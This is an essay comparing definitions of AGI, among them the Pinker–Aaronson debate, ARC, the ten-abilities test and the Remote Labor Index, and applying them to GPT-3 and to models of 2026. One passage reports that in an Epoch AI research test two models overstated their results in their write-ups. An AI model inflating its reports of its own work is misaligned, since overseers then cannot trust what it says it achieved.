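In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen called GPT "not the whole picture, but a big part" of AGI. He borrowed LeCun's comparison of machine learning to a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake itself, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. Branwen thought GPT-3 showed that learning from unlabelled data was finally making progress.

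nostalgebraist separated the model from the method of prompting. In a comment on his 2020 post, he rejected few-shot prompting as a component of AGI, because scores on most tasks showed no clear trend towards human level. He left open that transformers might have a part if something else made better use of them, such as another module that controlled their fine-tuning. In his 2021 draft, nostalgebraist wrote that larger language models "might end up as sub-systems in an AGI one day".

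Branwen's answer has held up best. Developers of the leading models in 2026 still start with GPT-3's kind of pretraining on text, then add fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This matches LeCun's cake analogy, except that reinforcement learning, the cherry in his version, has a much larger role. LeCun was right that prediction alone wouldn't be enough, but wrong that it would take a "completely different" approach.

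A result can also be a step in the sense of giving people a reason to think the goal is closer, and one commenter on nostalgebraist's post put numbers on this. GPT-3 had raised their estimate of the chance that transformative AI was at most five years away from about 20% to about 30%. By Bayes' rule, the evidence has to multiply the odds by

$$\frac{0.30/0.70}{0.20/0.80}\approx1.7$$

The commenter therefore treated GPT-3's results as about 1.7 times as likely if transformative AI was near as if it wasn't, which is fairly weak evidence. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, and AI hadn't done that by mid-2025. A 30% forecast is consistent with that outcome, so it wasn't necessarily bad.

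### Does "general intelligence" mean anything?

Pinker criticized the concept of AGI itself in a June 2022 exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). He found most descriptions of AGI either circular or mystical. He argued that "smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it doesn't explain what "smarter" means, and that no physical system could have a mystical power to solve any problem.

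Pinker proposed that intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. The same basketball strategy can be clever for a team trying to win and stupid for a team trying to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that AI would bring "just better and better gadgets", since even the best self-driving car doesn't need to be good at babysitting.

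His definition is very close to one that AI researchers already used for general intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined it as how well an agent can achieve goals across many kinds of environment, according to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*. The important addition is the variety of environments. If $s_i$ is how well a system attains goal $i$, its general ability can be written as a weighted average:

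$$G=\sum_i w_i s_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Calculating $G$ requires someone to choose the list of goals and the weights $w_i$. A system that is very good at mathematics and very bad at housework may get a high or a low score depending on that choice. Pinker's argument shows that general intelligence isn't a single quantity with one correct measurement, but the concept can still be meaningful. Pinker himself said that horsepower is a meaningful variable even though it doesn't explain how cars move.

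The writer Sarah Constantin pointed out that Pinker defends the general factor in human IQ, and asked why a similar quantity couldn't exist for machines. Aaronson published Pinker's reply a month later in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker argued that people's scores for vocabulary, memory and other tests rise and fall together, so one number can summarise them, but machines' abilities don't have to be related in this way. Since the 1970s, a few lines of code have been able to recall longer strings of digits than any person, but that code can't do anything else.

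GPT-3 could write a polished news article but got fewer than 1% of answers right on a test of reversing words. A person who can write such an article can almost certainly spell a word backwards, so in people the first skill is good evidence of the second. GPT-3's results are a strong argument against judging an AI system by a few tests designed for people.

### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

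Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, but argued that people could recognise an extreme case of it. He imagined a computer simulation of Albert Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster than the original and, given the physics of 1904, would discover special relativity in hours. He thought that many such simulations of great thinkers, working together, would soon dominate intellectual life, and that it would be strange to deny that they were superintelligent.

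Pinker made three objections. Einstein was no genius in many fields, and his proposal to prevent war was a world government. Speed also helps less than it seems to when a search grows exponentially. Suppose that scientists can check every theory that takes up to 50 bits to write down, which is about $2^{50}$ theories. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a thousandfold increase in speed adds only

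$$\log_2 1000\approx10\text{ bits}$$

His last objection was that scientists have to wait for experiments. If experiments take up half the time in a field and thinking takes up the rest, making the thinking a thousand times faster speeds up the whole by

$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/1000}\approx2$$

Aaronson replied that the exponential search is irrelevant because a simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's gift for finding the right theory without checking every candidate. His reply seems right. The argument about experiments is stronger, but it applies much less to mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking.

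In the July exchange, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine and recognise but no one will ever encounter. Aaronson answered that this was a different claim from Pinker's earlier one. He said that a perpetual motion machine is a coherent idea that physics rules out, but that Pinker had given no comparable reason why machines couldn't do everything important better than people. Aaronson added that someone in the 19th century could have mocked the idea of one device that plays music, keeps a calendar and orders food.

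Pinker's expectation of separate gadgets has held up less well than his point about definitions. He wrote in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email except to show off, but companies had been selling email-writing tools based on it since 2020. The leading language models of 2026 are general-purpose products. Developers found that training one large model on varied text gave it many skills at once, which gave them a commercial reason Pinker hadn't considered for building general systems.

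### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. They first drew up principles, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises. A system should be judged by what it can do, regardless of how it does it or whether it is conscious. The tasks used to assess it should have some real-world value and include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill. A system doesn't have to be in use to qualify, because a company might hold it back for legal or safety reasons.

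On these principles, it doesn't matter whether GPT-3 was mindless. The philosopher Henry Shevlin had written for Daily Nous that its inner workings were "a world away from those of intelligent agents", which may be true, but Morris and colleagues' scale measures only performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the levels:

| Level | Performance across a wide range of tasks |
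|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Comparable to an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least equal to the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least equal to the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least equal to the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and Google's Bard at level 1, "Emerging AGI". The first version of ChatGPT was a descendant of GPT-3, so GPT-3 belongs at about the bottom of the scale. Given that level's name, someone could say that a kind of AGI already existed in 2023, although most people use the term to mean something closer to level 2.

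The word "skilled" greatly affects how GPT-3 compares with people. GPT-3 could translate from French better than most people, because most people don't know French. It would therefore look superhuman at translation if compared with randomly chosen adults, but not if compared with translators. Todd argues that comparing it with translators is more useful because employers don't hire people at random.

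The scale also has only two levels for breadth, narrow and general, though it has several for performance. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality. On a scale like theirs, GPT-3 could rank well above a chess program in breadth without being classed as general.

### Reasoning without training for each task

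In 2020, Marcus and Davis described AGI as AI that could reason broadly, much as people do, without training for every task it meets. GPT-3 met the training condition better than any earlier model, because OpenAI had used the same parameters for dozens of tasks. But it could not reason broadly, as its answers about the grape juice and the sawn-off door showed.

Marcus made reliability an explicit requirement in 2022. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes his definition of AGI as having "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". To test for this, he proposed five tasks and required a single system to succeed at three or more. One task, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

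The reliability requirement matters because impressive successes alone, however many, can't satisfy it. A system that proves a famous theorem but fails one simple request in ten would be less reliable than a competent person. However, a definition that includes making coffee tests cameras and mechanical hands as well as intelligence.

### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, who was then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests of skill measure the wrong thing, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. With some terms left out, his formula is

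$$\text{intelligence}\approx\text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from that practice. If two players start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

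Whether GPT-3 was an efficient learner depends on whether its pretraining counts as experience. After pretraining, it could pick up some tasks from a handful of examples. But if pretraining counts, it was extremely inefficient. Pinker estimated its training text at half a trillion words, or 10,000 years of continuous speech. OpenAI actually used 300 billion tokens, which is a little over 4,000 years at the same rate, while children speak fairly well after three years.

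Chollet's paper also introduced a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. Memorised answers are of little use because each puzzle has its own rule.

Chollet described the early history of ARC-AGI scores in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024). Later versions of the test are harder.

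| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3, 2020 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o, 2024 | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, December 2024 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry, 2025 | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models, March 2026 | Below 1% |

GPT-3's score of zero on ARC is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had to read the grids as text. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 is too large to explain that way, although OpenAI had trained o3 on many of ARC's public practice puzzles. o3 also used a lot of computation, which would count against it under Chollet's definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

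*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports the ARC-AGI-2 score. The competition limited how much computation entries could use, and large commercial models later scored much higher.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures intelligence by the number of moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar interactive environment on first contact. To beat the test, a system has to use no more moves than people do, on average. People could solve all the environments, but the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. That figure doesn't cover Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out later.

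The pattern of scores may mean that each new version exposes a lack of general learning ability that success on the previous one had hidden, or that the puzzles measure a particular aptitude that matters less than Chollet thinks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the second possibility, noting that a system can know more than an educated adult and still score near the bottom on ARC. Both explanations are probably partly true, since o3 succeeded on the first version but was not a competent office worker.

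### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-wrote, defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper based its test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities. Psychologists derived the theory from more than a century of human test results. The test covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI.

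| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues didn't score GPT-3, but its total would almost certainly have been below GPT-4's 27%. GPT-3 handled only text, so it would have scored zero for vision and hearing. It would also have scored zero for storing memories, because it kept nothing from one prompt to the next. It was also weaker than GPT-4 at knowledge, reading and mathematics.

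This test partly answers Pinker's point about machines that recall digits and do nothing else, because it checks many abilities separately and doesn't assume that they go together. But the total is still an average with weights that somebody chose. Under equal weights, a model that could never remember anything new could score 90%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together, would treat each ability as essential:

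$$\left(0.9\times1\times1\times0.7\times0.4\times0\times0.4\times0.4\times0.6\times0.3\right)^{1/10}=0$$

From the same results, GPT-5 scores 57% by one method and zero by the other. The average is better for tracking progress, but the zero for memory may be more informative when deciding whether a system could replace a person in a job that lasts for years.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. Newer models would presumably score higher, since developers have kept improving reasoning, vision and memory. Todd, writing when GPT-5.4 was current, expected it to do better with suitable software around it, but not to reach 100% on all ten abilities. He also doubted that 100% would be enough, because some abilities are hard to test.

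### Paid work

OpenAI defines AGI, in a passage Todd quotes, as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". The definition avoids arguments about what intelligence is, and employers have a strong incentive to find out whether a system meets it. GPT-3 clearly didn't meet it, because it could draft an email for someone to check but couldn't take on a job, open the client's files and deliver the finished work.

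The Remote Labor Index gives a partial measure for newer systems. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

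That is more than a sixteenfold rise, but it doesn't meet OpenAI's definition. The agent did worse than the professional on most projects, and the index counts a tie as a success, while OpenAI's definition requires systems to outperform people. The index also covers only freelance projects, so even a score of 60% would leave most of the economy untested. Freelance projects have a clear brief and an end, which makes them easier to hand over than a job that involves managing staff, maintaining client relationships or working with one's hands.

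### Famous conjectures and an ordinary research problem

By late 2026, AI systems were far better than GPT-3 at mathematical research, and better than the human experts who had tried the same problems. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presented its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI in November.

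In his 2022 debate with Pinker, Aaronson predicted that by the end of the decade people would know much more about whether scaled-up language models could produce original mathematical proofs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), he reported that an AI system had proved a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that is named after him. The startup Physical Superintelligence ran the system on an unreleased Anthropic model, and it found the proof on the third day.

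These results don't establish general intelligence by any of the definitions above, because each covers only one field. But Marcus and Davis wanted machines to reason about problems that weren't in their training data, and an unsolved conjecture is a very demanding problem of that kind.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found much weaker results on another kind of research. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

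In their write-ups, both models overstated what they had achieved. They therefore failed to judge how well they had done, which is one of the metacognitive tasks in "Levels of AGI". Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem, even though they already knew of the human method.

Mathematics may be easier for AI partly because a computer can check a proof, so a system can try thousands of approaches and detect when one has worked. Researchers who test a training method have to pay for each experiment, wait for it and interpret a noisy result. Pinker had said that the pace of experiments would hold back even a very fast thinker. Epoch's test fits that argument, although slow experiments can't explain why human researchers did so much better.

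### GPT-3 and the models of 2026 compared

The next table applies each standard to GPT-3 and to the leading models of December 2026. Some entries are judgements, because nobody has run every test on every model.

| Standard | GPT-3 | Leading models of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Levels of AGI", level 1: as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of tasks | Roughly | Yes |
| "Levels of AGI", level 2: as good as the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | No | Probably not, though far above it in mathematics |
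| Marcus and Davis: broad reasoning without training for each task | Little training for each task, but poor reasoning | Much stronger reasoning, with reliability still in doubt |
| Chollet: efficient learning of new skills | 0% on ARC-AGI-1 | Unclear; earlier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten human abilities | Almost certainly below 27% | Probably above GPT-5's 57% |
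| OpenAI: better than people at most paid work | No | No; at least as good as a professional on 41.3% of freelance projects |

GPT-3 meets only the weakest standard, and even that is doubtful given how it handled everyday situations. The newer models do better than GPT-3 on every row where there is evidence, so they are progress under any of the definitions, but how much is left depends on which one is used. Someone could think the models passed human level some time ago if they judge by mathematics, or that the models have barely started if they judge by ARC-AGI-3.

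### Has AGI arrived?

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), from the consultancy Forrester, says that OpenAI's Astra meets a definition of artificial general intelligence that Forrester had published 13 months earlier. That definition describes the first of four stages, at which a system is "effective within a specific domain and under close supervision".

Forrester's definition is very easy to meet. It requires only one domain, where most definitions require many, and it allows close supervision, where OpenAI's requires high autonomy. On those criteria alone, even the GPT-3 email tools of 2020, whose users checked every draft, might qualify. Forrester deserves some credit for applying the definition it had already published instead of making it stricter, but people can accept everything it says about Astra and still deny that Astra is AGI.

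Early in 2026, Todd disagreed with people on social media who said that Claude Code and GPT-5.3 were already AGI. He compared AI with definitions of AGI from DeepMind, OpenAI, Hendrycks and colleagues, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton's definition requires a system to be at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Models were superhuman at some of these tasks but worse than almost everyone at others, such as running a project for more than a couple of days or learning from long experience. Todd also cited Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years.

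Some of this evidence is already out of date. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete half of tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Those were mostly software tasks with checkable answers, so they don't show that a model could organise redecorating a bathroom, Todd's example.

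Forrester and Todd largely agree about what models can and can't do. Forrester says that current models work unreliably, don't adapt to a user's preferences over months and don't build up the shared understanding that a colleague would. Todd cites much the same weaknesses as reasons not to call them AGI. Their disagreement about whether AGI has arrived is therefore almost entirely about what the term means. Whether models will soon overcome these weaknesses is an empirical question that a better definition won't settle.

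*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a more detailed list of human mental abilities for an AGI to match. The paper on the "north-star goal" argues that AI research shouldn't aim for AGI at all. Todd suggests naming the particular ability that matters, such as automating AI research or doing most remote jobs as cheaply as a skilled person. Epoch's test and the Remote Labor Index are evidence about those two abilities, whether or not the systems that have them are called AGI.

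The AGI label still influences what people expect. Forrester tells companies that writing "competent AGI" on the whiteboard should change their next planning meeting. Todd, by contrast, worries that if people hear AGI is already here and see that life is much the same, they may conclude it was never a big deal and be unprepared for systems that really can do almost everything a person can.
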